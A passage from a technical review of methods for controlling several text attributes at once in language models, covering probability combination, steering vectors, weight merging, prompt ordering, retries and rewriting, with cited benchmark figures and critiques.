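Here sᵢ is the chosen strength, p₀ is the probability without any attribute instruction, and M keeps the result on the same scale as the original model's scores. The derivation gives cᵢ = 1 + 1/pᵢ, so an instruction has more influence when it makes a token unlikely, and can almost rule that token out. But cᵢ becomes enormous when pᵢ is close to zero, so the working version replaces pᵢ in the fraction with σ(pᵢ), the same kind of function as in the gates.

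The replacement removes most of the difference from ordinary addition. Since pᵢ lies between 0 and 1, σ(pᵢ) lies between 0.5 and about 0.73, and cᵢ lies between about 2.4 and 3. The weights are therefore nearly constant, so we should expect modest gains.

Yang and colleagues tested Palette with instructions that overlapped. They had the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 continue film reviews under two instructions, one for non-toxic text with a slightly negative sentiment and one for a very positive sentiment. Averaged over ten ratios of the instructions' strengths, the score for positive sentiment was 0.556 with Palette and 0.533 with ordinary addition. With the sentiments reversed, the gain was 1.3 percentage points. With a third instruction, for a child's tone and some negative sentiment, Palette scored about 2.4 points higher than addition. Palette's text was also much more predictable,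 with a perplexity of 6.6 against 15.5 for addition, which could mean that it was more fluent or that it was blander.

A further test checked for double counting. When the non-toxicity instruction leaned towards the same sentiment as the other instruction, the sentiment score rose by 0.6% to 0.7% with ordinary addition and by 0.2% with Palette. The results fit the prediction, but the changes are tiny. The main comparison reports sentiment and perplexity but not toxicity, so it doesn't show that the texts had both requested attributes.

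### Trained controllers beside instructions

Prompting a language model with instructions first overtook trained controllers on fluency and sentiment. The PriorControl paper briefly compares its method with a pre-January 2023 version of ChatGPT, controlling one attribute at a time. ChatGPT scored 99.9% on sentiment and 98.4% on non-toxicity, compared with PriorControl's 97.1% and 90.7%, and its perplexity was 14, compared with 54. For topic control, ChatGPT scored only 77.5%, while PriorControl scored 95.9%.

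ChatGPT was weak on topic partly because it interpreted labels differently from the dataset. It did worst on "world", at 60.7%. The dataset uses this label for international news, often about wars and diplomacy, but ChatGPT wrote about cities as models for global development. PriorControl had learned from examples what the label covered. Trained controllers could therefore still be useful when someone has many examples of an attribute, such as a hotel chain's house style, but no good description of it. However, a newer model could infer the style from examples in its prompt.

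With two attributes, the older methods had no clear advantage in fluency either. In Lorandi and Belz's tests of sentiment and topic together, average perplexity was 34 for Llama 2 with a plain instruction, 36 for PPLM and 47 for PriorControl, although Llama 2's figure varied widely between runs. PriorControl's joint accuracy was about five points higher than that of Llama 2, a 2023 model. This is a small lead, given that PriorControl needs training data and separate settings for each combination.

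Combining probabilities is still useful with general-purpose models because it gives the user a numerical setting for each attribute. In tests of Palette on sentiment, a higher strength setting generally produced a higher sentiment score. However, the method needs access to the model's next-token probabilities, and each added instruction requires another run of the model for every token. The setting also may not control how strongly each text expresses the attribute. When the PriorControl researchers moved the weight in ten steps from fully negative to fully positive, the share of texts that a classifier judged positive rose steadily from 0.8% to 86.3%, and was 33.6% at the halfway point. A mixture of positive and negative texts would produce the same percentages, but a user who wants a mildly positive review needs each text to be mildly positive.

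## Adding several steering vectors

Steering vectors also give the user a numerical setting for each attribute, and the model runs only once per token, however many attributes the user requests. The simplest way to combine them is to add them all to the model's activations h:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Each v is a vector of length 1 for one attribute, and its α sets how strongly it is applied. In Radevski and colleagues' tests of constraints that a program can check, plain steering vectors almost always failed. Most studies use steering vectors for looser attributes, such as tone and personality, and their results conflict on whether adding several vectors works.

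### Overlap and dilution

Two vectors overlap if they point partly in the same direction. The cosine of the angle between them measures this. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 if they are opposite. When several vectors are active, the total push along the vector for attribute i is:

Push on i = αᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ αⱼ × cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

Suppose a user adds five vectors, each with a strength of 1, and every pair has a cosine of 0.3. Each attribute gets the intended push of 1 plus an unwanted push of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 from the other four. If the user wants more of all five attributes, the text will have too much of each. If the user wants less of one attribute and more of the other four, the push on that attribute is −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, which is in the wrong direction.

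A user who knows the cosines can correct for the overlap by solving for the strengths. To give all five attributes a push of exactly 1, the user sets each vector's strength to 0.45. To lower one attribute by 1 and raise the other four by 1, the user sets the lowered attribute's vector to −2.0 and each of the others to 0.84. The combined push is then about one and a half times as long as when all five attributes go up.

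Steering with too long a vector makes the text incoherent. If k orthogonal vectors all have strength α, their sum has length α√k. If the text stays coherent only up to a total length L, each vector can have a strength of at most L/√k. Two attributes can therefore each have 71% of the strength that one could have alone, and five can each have 45%. This dilution occurs even if the vectors don't overlap.

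Overlap between the vectors makes dilution less severe when all the attributes should increase together. If five vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.3, each can have only 30% of the strength that one could have alone. But the other four also push partly in its direction, so each attribute gets 66% of the push that a single vector would give it.

These calculations assume that an attribute grows in proportion to the push and that coherence depends only on the push's length, but real models are less regular. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* that the effect of a vector for seeking power peaked at about half the standard strength and then declined. An unwanted push from other vectors could therefore carry an attribute past its peak and weaken it.

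Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) measured dilution fairly directly in diffusion language models, which start with masked or scrambled text and refine all the words together over many steps. In *Steering Without Breaking*, they steered sentiment, topic and style, alone and in every combination. For each request, they chose the strength that gave the best control without making perplexity or fluency much worse. Between single attributes and combinations, average classifier confidence fell from 89.5% to 75.8% in MDLM and from 97.7% to 89.7% in SEDD, both small models.

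The three attributes count equally in both averages, so a harder mix of attributes cannot explain the fall in accuracy. Overlap between the vectors is unlikely to be the main cause, because each attribute's controller changed a nearly separate set of internal features. But attributes can affect each other through the text, because some, such as positive sentiment and formality, tend to occur together.

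### Does plain addition work?

The most discouraging results come from van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They tried to steer Llama 2 7B Chat towards five behaviours at once: agreeableness, opposition to immigration, a preference for immediate rewards, wealth-seeking, and agreement with the user's politics. The model answered two-option questions, and the score for each behaviour was the share of answers that matched it.

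They combined the five vectors into one in eight ways, by summing or averaging them, using equal strengths or the strengths that had worked best individually, and adding or subtracting the result. Only the preference for immediate rewards still shifted substantially in the intended direction. Adding the combined vector generally made answers against immigration less common instead of more common. Some versions made the model give almost the same answer to every question. The vector for political agreement was a poor test of combination, though, because it had little effect even on its own.

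Results improved when the researchers put each vector in its own layer, using layers 11 to 15. The effects on wealth-seeking and immediate rewards were about as large as when each vector was used alone, but the effects on agreeableness and immigration were smaller and less stable. At a strength of 1, the model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points. However, the researchers tried 81 strengths with separate layers and only eight versions of the combined vector, so part of the improvement may come from the more thorough search.

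Adding each vector at a separate layer also worked for Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*. They made each vector by comparing activations for prompts with and without an instruction about format, length or the use of particular words. They concluded that a model can handle several such constraints at once, but the evidence is limited. According to Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, this was a side experiment with two constraints, one model and a small set of prompts.

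Kang and colleagues argue that earlier attempts failed because researchers had not chosen the right layer and strength for each vector. They tested two Llama models and two Qwen models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The attributes included conciseness and the language of the answer, which could be any of nine languages other than English. For each attribute they tried four layers and five strengths. The language vector worked best in an early layer and the conciseness vector nearer the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 with a strength of 4, and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with a strength of 6.

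Kang and colleagues' score is the harmonic mean of three averages: the share of answers in the right language, the reduction in length, and relevance as rated by a judge model. The harmonic mean is low if any of the three is low. If 95% of answers are in the right language, the average length falls by 80% and relevance is 50%, the harmonic mean is about 70%, compared with an ordinary average of 75%. But like per-attribute accuracy, the score doesn't show whether the same answers met all three requirements.

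Steering for both language and conciseness generally scored below a plain instruction to answer briefly in the requested language, and results varied widely between languages. When asked how vaccination works and what herd immunity is, the steered model answered, "Vakzine schützt vor Infektionen: - Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit, keine Schmerzen." The researchers count this as a success. The answer is short and in German, but it has several grammatical errors and leaves out herd immunity.

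The evidence for plain addition therefore comes mainly from another pair of attributes, language and a behaviour that models often refuse when asked for it in words. Steering did better than instructions for this pair in all four models, and also for all three attributes together. But the refusals made instructions easier to beat, and results varied even more between languages for three attributes than for two. Kang and colleagues describe this as partial success.

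They suggest that near-orthogonality explains when addition works. The cosines between their vectors were mostly close to zero, but the language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly in later layers, particularly for languages that the model splits into more tokens. This fits the weaker results for that pair, but a few pairs are not enough to establish a rule, and they added these two vectors in earlier layers, where the overlap was smaller. Unrelated vectors are also nearly orthogonal by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a cosine near zero does not show that two vectors are especially suitable for adding together.

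Adding several vectors at the same layer does not always fail. Kang and colleagues put two of the three vectors in the same layer when they combined all three attributes. They also cite Cao and colleagues, who had partial success adding vectors for wealth and power at one layer.

### Using one classifier for every attribute

Many researchers have given up on plain addition and train a controller to combine attributes. K-Steering, which Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, developed, replaces the separate vectors with a single classifier:

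1. The researchers prompt a model to answer questions in different tones and record its activations at one layer.
2. They train a small neural network to recognise the tone from the activations. For each tone, the network produces a score called a logit.
3. When a user requests certain tones, the program calculates a loss that falls as their logits rise. The user can also list tones to avoid, whose logits increase the loss.
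4. The program calculates the gradient of this loss, the direction in which a change to the activations would increase it fastest, and moves the activations the opposite way.

As formulas, the last two steps are:

L(h) = −(average logit of requested tones) + (average logit of unwanted tones)

h′ = h − α × ∇L(h)

The program can repeat the move several times, taking a smaller step each time. Because the classifier is not linear, the direction can change with the text. The classifier can also learn that the combined effect of two tones on the activations differs from the sum of their separate effects.

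Oozeer and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on requests for one, two or three attributes, chosen from six conversational tones or ten debate styles. In the main test, K-Steering took a single step. They compared it mainly with averaging the separate steering vectors. Averaging k vectors divides each one's strength by k, but the researchers then searched for the largest overall strength that kept the text coherent, as judged by GPT-4o mini. This search can undo the division by k, but the limit on coherence still dilutes each vector.

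K-Steering did better than averaging the vectors for every model and every number of attributes. On Llama 3.2 3B with three tones, averaging did worse than no steering. Another method, which learns 256 vectors without labels and picks those that suit the request, tied with K-Steering in one case and did worse in the others.

How the researchers built the separate vectors probably added to the problem. Each vector is the difference between the activations for one tone and those for the other five, so it pushes away from tones that the user may also want. If the six tones were equally far apart, any two vectors would have a cosine of −0.2. In a request for three tones, the other two vectors would then cancel 40% of each vector's push toward its own tone. Vectors that compare each tone with neutral text might have been a stronger baseline.

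The scores also come from a classifier that reads the model's last-layer activations rather than the finished text. To check them, Oozeer and colleagues chose the 15 cases in which the two methods differed most and asked a judge model which texts showed the requested attributes more strongly. The judge agreed with the classifier in 10 of the 15. A judge choosing at random would agree at least 10 times about 15% of the time, so the check is only weak evidence that readers would notice the improvement.

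### Deciding when to use each vector

MAT-Steer keeps a separate vector for each attribute but learns when to apply it. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, train a gate gᵢ for each attribute, which reads the activations at each token and sets the vector's strength there:

h′ = h + g₁(h) × v₁ + … + gₖ(h) × vₖ

Training adjusts the vectors and gates together. One part of the training objective rewards orthogonal vectors, which reduces overlap. Another rewards gates that stay closed most of the time, which reduces dilution because fewer vectors are active at once.

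The gates were selective. On toxic text, the average weight was 0.61 for the toxicity vector and 0.14 for vectors for other attributes, such as truthfulness and bias. On neutral text, the weights stayed at or below 0.12. Orthogonality accounted for only part of the method's success. A partial version with the orthogonality requirement reached 54.4% accuracy, while the complete method reached 61.9%.

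This approach suits attributes that matter at different moments. A model can correct toxicity in one answer and a false claim in another without needing both vectors at full strength at once. Oozeer and colleagues object that the datasets used for MAT-Steer combine separate yes-or-no tasks and do not require several attributes in the same response. The gates, like FreeCtrl's alternating controllers, are less useful for attributes that must hold throughout a text, such as formality.

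Diffusion models offer another way to separate attributes in time. In MDLM, half of the change associated with topic happens in the first 2% of refinement steps, while half of the change associated with sentiment takes 23%. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah therefore apply each controller most strongly while its attribute is forming. For combinations of attributes on MDLM, this schedule raised average confidence from 75.8% to 78.0% and lowered perplexity from 85.5 to 70.7. On SEDD, confidence fell slightly, from 89.7% to 88.6%, but perplexity more than halved. On MDLM, steering also changed attributes the user had not asked to change, by up to 57 percentage points with constant strength and up to 33 with the schedule.

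The researchers also found that steering attributes at the same strength can affect them very differently. The features for topic distinguished texts two to three times as sharply as those for sentiment, so topic tended to dominate. Steering the easier attributes less strongly raised confidence by 6.4 points on MDLM when steering was constant, but lowered it by 6.7 points on LLaDA, a larger diffusion model. Ordinary language models don't refine a whole text in steps, so the timing schedule would not transfer to them directly.

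### Training each vector with the others switched on

A vector can also fail because other vectors have changed the activations it has to work on. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, address this with Sequential Adaptive Steering. They control the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Their method has four steps:

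1. For each trait, the program chooses the layer whose activations best separate texts with a high level of the trait from texts with a low level.
2. For the first trait, the researchers train a linear classifier on ordinary activations. The classifier's weights become the steering vector.
3. For the second trait, they add the first vector at random strengths while the model processes the training texts. They train the second classifier on a mixture of these shifted activations and ordinary ones.
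4. They continue in the same way, with all the earlier vectors active at random strengths.

The random strengths reduce the overlap. Suppose the first vector controls extraversion and the second controls agreeableness. If agreeable texts also tend to be more extraverted, an ordinary classifier will use signs of extraversion to recognise agreeableness. After random steering, extraversion varies for reasons unrelated to agreeableness, so the classifier has to rely on other differences. Vectors trained this way had much smaller cosines with each other than vectors trained separately.

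The main test targeted high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness in Llama 3 8B. The model wrote short answers to statements from a personality questionnaire, and GPT-4 rated the traits from 1 to 5.

| Method | Extraversion (raise) | Neuroticism (raise) | Agreeableness (lower) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 10.0 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.2 |
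| Sequential training | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.5 |
| Sequential training, random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.8 |

Separately trained vectors barely changed the traits and made the text much less natural. These vectors also acted in different layers, so using separate layers was not enough to make plain addition work when the vectors overlapped. The choice of layer still mattered, since with random layers sequential training lost nearly all its effect and extraversion fell below its level without steering.

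The successful version raised perplexity by 46%, close to the 50% limit that Hoppe and colleagues use when they set a vector's strength. They report that the highest safe strength for each trait falls as more traits are active, as we would expect from dilution. Training can remove overlap between vectors, but too much total steering still degrades the model's output. The evidence also comes from very short answers, so we don't know whether the personality would stay consistent over a long text.

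### Warmth without sycophancy

Moving two traits in opposite directions is a hard test for any of these methods. Ogasawara and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that should be warm towards patients without agreeing with everything they say. Warmth and sycophancy have similar vectors, so lowering one tends to lower the other.

Their remedy describes the activations with a separate coordinate zᵢ for each trait:

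h = r + z₁v₁ + … + zₖvₖ

The remainder r, the part of the activations orthogonal to all the trait vectors, stays unchanged. One version of the method adds a fixed amount to each coordinate, and another sets each coordinate to a chosen level. If a text is already as warm as the user wants, the second version adds no more warmth.

The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat, in percent, when the aim was less sycophancy and more warmth.

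| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy only | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth only | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, adding to coordinates | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, setting coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Reducing sycophancy lowered warmth by 35 points. The new methods recovered about 13 points more than plain addition did, without increasing sycophancy, but warmth was still well below its original level. Ogasawara and colleagues think the two traits are partly inseparable. Another possible reason, based on the formula, is that changing the coordinate for warmth still moves the activations along the original warmth vector. The method therefore changes how much of each vector the program adds, but not the vector's direction. The warmth vector was weak even on its own, raising warmth by only 4.5 points.

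### Which personality traits combine

Tests of a few chosen traits can't show how common such problems are. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B. The traits include the Big Five as well as humour, optimism, sarcasm, assertiveness and a tendency to exaggerate. For each pair, the researchers added both vectors at layer 20, each at the highest strength they had used for single traits. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, then rated each trait from 0 to 100.

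The researchers compared each trait's score with its highest score when steered alone. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points, dominant if one trait scored at least 50 while the other lost more than 20, and destructive if both lost more than 20. A pair can meet the definitions of both dominant and destructive, for example if both traits fall from 90 to 60, so the exact counts depend on how the researchers classified such cases.

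Of the 171 pairs, 64 were constructive, 67 were dominant and 40 were destructive. The outcome depended on whether the model already expressed the traits without steering. Zeng and colleagues call a trait natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains little from it, and steerable if it starts lower and gains at least 10 points.

| Traits in the pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Total |
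|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 | 48 |
| Both steerable | 35 | 45 | 40 | 120 |

All the destructive pairs consisted of two steerable traits. When a natural trait and a steerable one did not combine well, the model still expressed the natural trait. This is plausible, since the model expresses a natural trait even without its vector. But only three of the 19 traits were natural, so the 51 pairs that include one are not independent evidence.

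The 40 destructive pairs probably failed for several reasons. Some combinations, such as optimism with sombreness or agreeableness with anger, are difficult for any writer. Others may have failed because the push was too large. Two orthogonal vectors at full strength make a push about 1.4 times as long as one, and the researchers did not reduce the strengths to compensate. They also did not test whether a random vector of the same length would do as much damage. The experiment therefore does not distinguish overlap from dilution, and some of these pairs might work at lower strengths or in separate layers.

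### A theorem about two traits

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, offer a theory of when two traits can be combined. They add the vector for one trait at its full strength and the vector for another at strength λ:

h′ = h + v₁ + λ × v₂

The theorem has three main assumptions. Each vector alone must bring its trait close to the maximum score. Near the model's usual activations, a trait's score must change almost in proportion to the push along its vector, with an error that grows with the square of the push. Steering towards a trait must amplify one direction in the activations and have only a small effect on the rest.

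Let c be the cosine between the two vectors. If c is zero or positive, the theorem states that both traits will be close to their maximum when:

λ ≥ 1 − c + a small error

With a cosine of 0.3, the second vector needs a strength λ of only about 0.7, because the first vector supplies the other 0.3. If the cosine is negative, then by the theorem no value of λ can bring both traits close to their maximum. With a cosine of −0.3, any positive λ reduces the push on the first trait to 1 − 0.3λ.

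That second result depends on keeping the strength of the first vector at 1. If the user can raise both strengths to 1.43, each vector cancels 0.43 of the other's push, leaving a push of 1 for each trait. The combined push is then about 20% longer than for two orthogonal vectors, so whether this works depends on how large a push the model can tolerate. In this simple calculation, the trade-off comes from the limit on strength, although Ma and colleagues describe it as inherent.

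The assumptions are also least likely to hold when users add several strong vectors, which is when they most need the theorem. A small push may have a proportional effect, but a large combined push can move the activations far outside the range where this is true. The paper gives no proof of the theorem, and its experiments measure single traits rather than combinations.

### Merging traits into the weights, or asking for them

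Developers can also add personality traits to a model's weights. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one for a high level and one for a low level of each Big Five trait. Subtracting the original weights from a copy's weights gives a vector φ for that trait. To combine five traits, the researchers add their vectors to the original weights θ:

θ′ = θ + α × (φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ + φ₄ + φ₅)

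The researchers tested all 32 combinations of high and low levels of five personality traits, at four strengths each. The model answered questionnaire items in an interview, and a GPT model rated its personality. The correlation between the chosen strength and the measured trait was above 0.9 when the researchers added a single vector. With all five vectors, it averaged 0.58, ranging from 0.42 for neuroticism to 0.69 for conscientiousness.

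Sun and colleagues found cosines above 0.3 across the ten vectors and attribute the weaker control to this overlap. All ten copies had learned from similar dialogues, so each vector probably combines a shared component for conversational style with its own component for personality. If five vectors had equal length and cosines of exactly 0.3, the shared component would make up about two thirds of the squared length of their sum. Much of the change to the model would then be unrelated to the requested traits.

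An experiment with subtraction also suggests that the vectors share a component. Subtracting the vector for low agreeableness should make the model more agreeable, but its agreeableness score fell from 4.24 to 3.60. The equivalent scores fell for all five traits, although Sun and colleagues describe them as rising. Some answers contained disclaimers that an AI has no feelings, which suggests that subtraction reduced the model's ability to converse naturally.

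Besides overlap, the narrower range of strengths may have lowered the correlation. The model followed instructions less well when the five strengths added up to more than 2, so the researchers used strengths of only 0.1 to 0.4 for each trait, compared with 0.1 to 2 for single traits. Over a narrower range, the same random variation in the scores hides more of the effect. If personality changed in proportion to the strength and the random variation stayed constant, a correlation of 0.95 over the wide range would fall to about 0.57 over the narrow one, even without interference between traits.

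One comparison does point to interference, because the range of strengths was the same in both conditions. A method called DaRE sets a random half of the changes in each vector to zero and doubles the rest, so fewer changes from different vectors affect the same weights. It raised the average correlation from 0.58 to 0.65.

Simple instructions controlled the questionnaire scores better, with an average correlation of 0.83 for five traits. The researchers described the desired personality with adjectives, a method from Serapio-García and colleagues. For each trait, the prompt contained five adjectives for a high or low level, with "very" or "a bit" to change the intensity. The correlation was highest for extraversion, at 0.96, and lowest for openness, at 0.54. Instructions did better partly because a prompt can ask for a very strong version of all five traits, whereas the merged models had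 to keep each one weak.

The advantage disappeared when the models described themselves in 300 words. The researchers measured personality in these descriptions with a program that counts types of words, and the average correlation was 0.29 with instructions and 0.30 with merged vectors and DaRE. Both methods therefore had much less control over ordinary writing than over answers to questions about personality. The program may miss much of what a reader would notice, but questionnaire scores alone are not enough to show that a personality will come across in a text.

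## Prompt order, retries and rewriting

Most people who use a language model cannot change its weights or activations, but they can reword the prompt, generate several texts and keep the best one, or have a model rewrite a text until it has every requested attribute. These methods also work alongside trained controllers. For example, Radevski and colleagues combined their steering tokens with written instructions.

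### The order of the requests

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, combined 200 tasks with sets of seven compatible constraints and presented each set in 12 orders. They ranked the constraints by how often models failed them, then gave each order a score:

Order score = (pairs with the harder constraint first − pairs with the easier one first) / number of pairs

The score is 1 if the constraints run from hardest to easiest and −1 if they run from easiest to hardest. Most of the six models did better with the hardest constraints first. The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama 3 8B. In the last two columns, the user gave the task first and then added one constraint per turn, and accuracy is measured only on the final text.

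| Constraint | One prompt, easy first | One prompt, hard first | Several turns, easy first | Several turns, hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (hardest) | 27.5 | 30.0 | 62.6 | 44.1 |
| Language of the response | 28.2 | 67.1 | 64.0 | 70.9 |
| Format | 71.1 | 78.0 | 21.6 | 81.4 |
| Opening or closing words | 62.9 | 57.4 | 10.8 | 72.6 |
| Postscripts and placeholders (easiest) | 81.2 | 74.6 | 16.6 | 87.2 |
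| Average over all constraints | 53.3 | 61.0 | 44.5 | 70.7 |
| Joint accuracy | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

Putting the hard constraints first within a single prompt raised average accuracy by about eight points. The constraint on response language gained the most from moving towards the front, while the easiest constraints lost a few points by moving to the back. Joint accuracy nearly doubled, but only to 3.5%.

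Splitting a task into several turns helped with one order of requests and hurt with the other, and the two orders differed by 26 points. The reason is different here. The model revises its text at every turn, and a later revision can undo an earlier one. Few final texts kept a postscript requested at the start, but most included one requested at the end. Length control was also better when the length was requested last.

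Vasileva found almost no effect of position. The benchmark shuffled the constraints in every prompt, and the absolute correlation between a constraint's position and its success averaged 0.029. The sign of the correlation varied with the number of constraints. A correlation this small can still reflect a modest effect, because at a success rate near 50% it corresponds to a difference of about four percentage points between the first and last positions.

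The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Vasileva cites an effect of up to 25% from *Order Matters*, but that figure comes from the multi-turn test, and Vasileva used single prompts. Vasileva also tested whether a constraint is met more often in some positions, not whether sorting the whole list by difficulty helps.

Averaging over 15 models could also cancel out opposite biases. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Li and others in which GPT-4 more often included required words from the start of a list, while Llama 3 8B more often included those near the end. But Llama 3 8B was better at responding in the required language when that constraint came early, so the bias may depend on the kind of request as well as the model. According to Kutomanov, *Prompt Design at Scale* similarly found that placing rules in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or in the user's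 message helped some models and hurt others.

Zeng and colleagues propose attention as the cause. They used gradients to estimate how much each part of the prompt influenced Llama 3 8B's output, and found that the constraints had the most influence when the hardest came first. The two kinds of constraint that lost accuracy in this order also lost influence. But they did not change the model's attention directly, so the result is only a correlation.

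### Repeating the requests

Repetition helps most when requests are far from the place where the model has to apply them. In *MMMT-IF* (2024), models answered questions about images over 20 turns, and new rules about the form of the answers were added between questions. Three models followed an average of 81% of the rules at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised this share by an average of 22.3 percentage points, so much of the difficulty was in finding the rules again. Vasileva's prompts were short and listed all the constraints together, which made them much easier to find.

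Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested reminders in single prompts. Three models had to follow one formatting rule while doing other work, such as solving arithmetic problems. With five added problems, compliance fell from 86–89% to 67–72%. In another version, which put the rule under a prominent heading and ended the prompt with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions, compliance was 93–100%.

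This comparison exaggerates the reminder's effect, because the second version also removed a task. A prompt in the first version might ask for an essay in capital letters and then for solutions to five arithmetic problems. In the second version, the model only had to solve the problems in capital letters. This may be why compliance was often higher than when the prompt had no added work. Mittal also did not test the heading and the reminder separately.

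The pattern of failures still suggests that models lose track of some rules. With one arithmetic problem added, DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points, while its compliance with a ban on certain words did not change. Unlike the ban, which applies at every word, the closing phrase matters only after the model has written everything else. The exact figures are uncertain because each type of rule was tested with only six prompts.

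Even with the reminder, adding a formatting rule also lowered the models' accuracy on the tasks themselves, by 3 to 11 points on single arithmetic problems and multiple-choice questions. Mittal highlights a much larger fall, from 93% to 27% for o4-mini, but the first figure is for one problem and the second is for three at once. When Mittal combined up to five formatting rules in one prompt, joint accuracy again declined sharply.

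### Planning and self-correction

Vasileva tested three ways of reducing the decline in joint accuracy, each on three models. In the first, the prompt told the model to plan before writing. Compared with a control that had the same token allowance but no planning instruction, this made no clear difference. The fitted curves for accuracy on individual constraints were:

Without a plan: 93.0% × 0.948ᵏ⁻¹

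With a plan: 90.2% × 0.952ᵏ⁻¹

Both give about 64% for eight constraints. GPT-5.5's joint accuracy fell below 50% at seven constraints with a plan and at eight without one. Two of the models always produced the plan, so failure to produce one cannot explain the result. Harada and colleagues found that more reasoning improved joint accuracy, but models that already reason before answering may gain little from an instruction to plan.

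In the second test, each model had to check and correct its own text. Joint accuracy did not change for Claude 4.7 Opus, but rose by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Vasileva suggests that correction helps most where models meet individual constraints least reliably. The second pass may also have helped DeepSeek by giving it more room for output, since a larger token allowance alone had improved its results.

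### What retries can achieve

The third test generated five texts per prompt and counted a success if any of them met every constraint. Suppose one text succeeds with probability p, tries are independent, and a perfect checker picks out any success. Then the probability of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The average joint accuracy for eight constraints is 5.7%, so a user would need 40 tries for a 90% chance of success. If joint accuracy is 50%, four tries are enough.

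Five tries moved the point at which success fell below 50% by only one or two constraints. Independent tries should have moved it further. Five of them have a 50% chance of at least one success when each has a 12.9% chance, and on the curve that Vasileva fitted to average joint accuracy, accuracy falls from 50% to 12.9% over about 3.6 constraints. But that curve averages over strong and weak models, so it may not describe any of the three models in this test.

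The table below replaces it with an estimate for each model. The estimate is the model's average accuracy on individual constraints, raised to the power of the number of constraints. The last two columns show the largest gain in joint accuracy from five tries and the gain that Vasileva calculated for independent tries.

| Model | Estimated threshold, one try | Estimated threshold, five independent tries | Observed gain (points) | Gain if independent (points) |
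|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 22 | 53 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 3 | 6 | 22 | 54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 4 | 24 | 51 |

By this estimate, independent tries would have moved the thresholds by only two or three constraints. The actual threshold for Claude 4.6 Opus moved by two, from three to five, so the thresholds are only weak evidence that tries fail together. The estimate may be too low for GPT-5.2, because its refusals make failures coincide.

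The gains in joint accuracy are much stronger evidence. A predicted gain of 53 points is close to the largest that five tries can give, which occurs when a single try succeeds about 33% of the time. Five independent tries would then succeed about 87% of the time, but a gain of 22 points raises the success rate to only about 55%.

Differences between prompts could produce this result even if repeated tries at the same prompt were independent. Suppose a model can never satisfy 45% of the prompts and satisfies each of the others 60% of the time. One try succeeds on 33% of all prompts and five succeed on 54%. Forty tries would succeed on only 55%, because the model can never satisfy the rest. The estimate that 40 tries would give a 90% chance of success is therefore far too optimistic for a model like this.

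Vasileva concludes that models repeat the same failure, even though nearly all the texts differed in wording. The published gains show that the same prompts tend to fail, but they don't show whether the same constraint fails each time. Repeated refusals could explain some of GPT-5.2's failures, but not those of Llama 4 Maverick, which hardly ever refused.

### Rewriting towards a target

Rewriting a failed text can keep what was right about it, which a retry discards. In *Multi-Attribute Constraint Satisfaction via Language Model Rewriting* (2024), Baheti, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a small model as an editor that can revise text from any source. They controlled the sentiment and complexity of Yelp reviews, with five levels of each, giving 25 combinations.

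1. Llama 2 7B wrote variations of existing reviews at different levels of sentiment or complexity.
2. Two trained scorers rated every variation, on a scale of 1 to 5 for sentiment and −2 to 2 for complexity.
3. The editor, a version of TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters, learned from pairs of variations. It received one text, its scores and the target ranges, and had to produce the other text.
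4. In use, the editor rewrote a review up to five times, with the scorers rating each result.

Most pairs differed in only one attribute, so the researchers selected training pairs to cover changes in both attributes more evenly.

To compare rewrites, they first calculate a satisfaction score f for each attribute. It is 1 inside the target range and falls in a straight line to 0 at the far end of the scale. The reward for a rewrite is:

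Reward = f(new text) + [f(new text) − f(old text)]

Suppose the target for sentiment is a rating of 3.5 to 4.5. A review rated 2 has a satisfaction score of (2 − 1) / (3.5 − 1) = 0.4. If a rewrite raises the rating to 3, its satisfaction score is 0.8 and its reward is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. The program adds the rewards for both attributes and the scores for fluency and similarity to the previous text.

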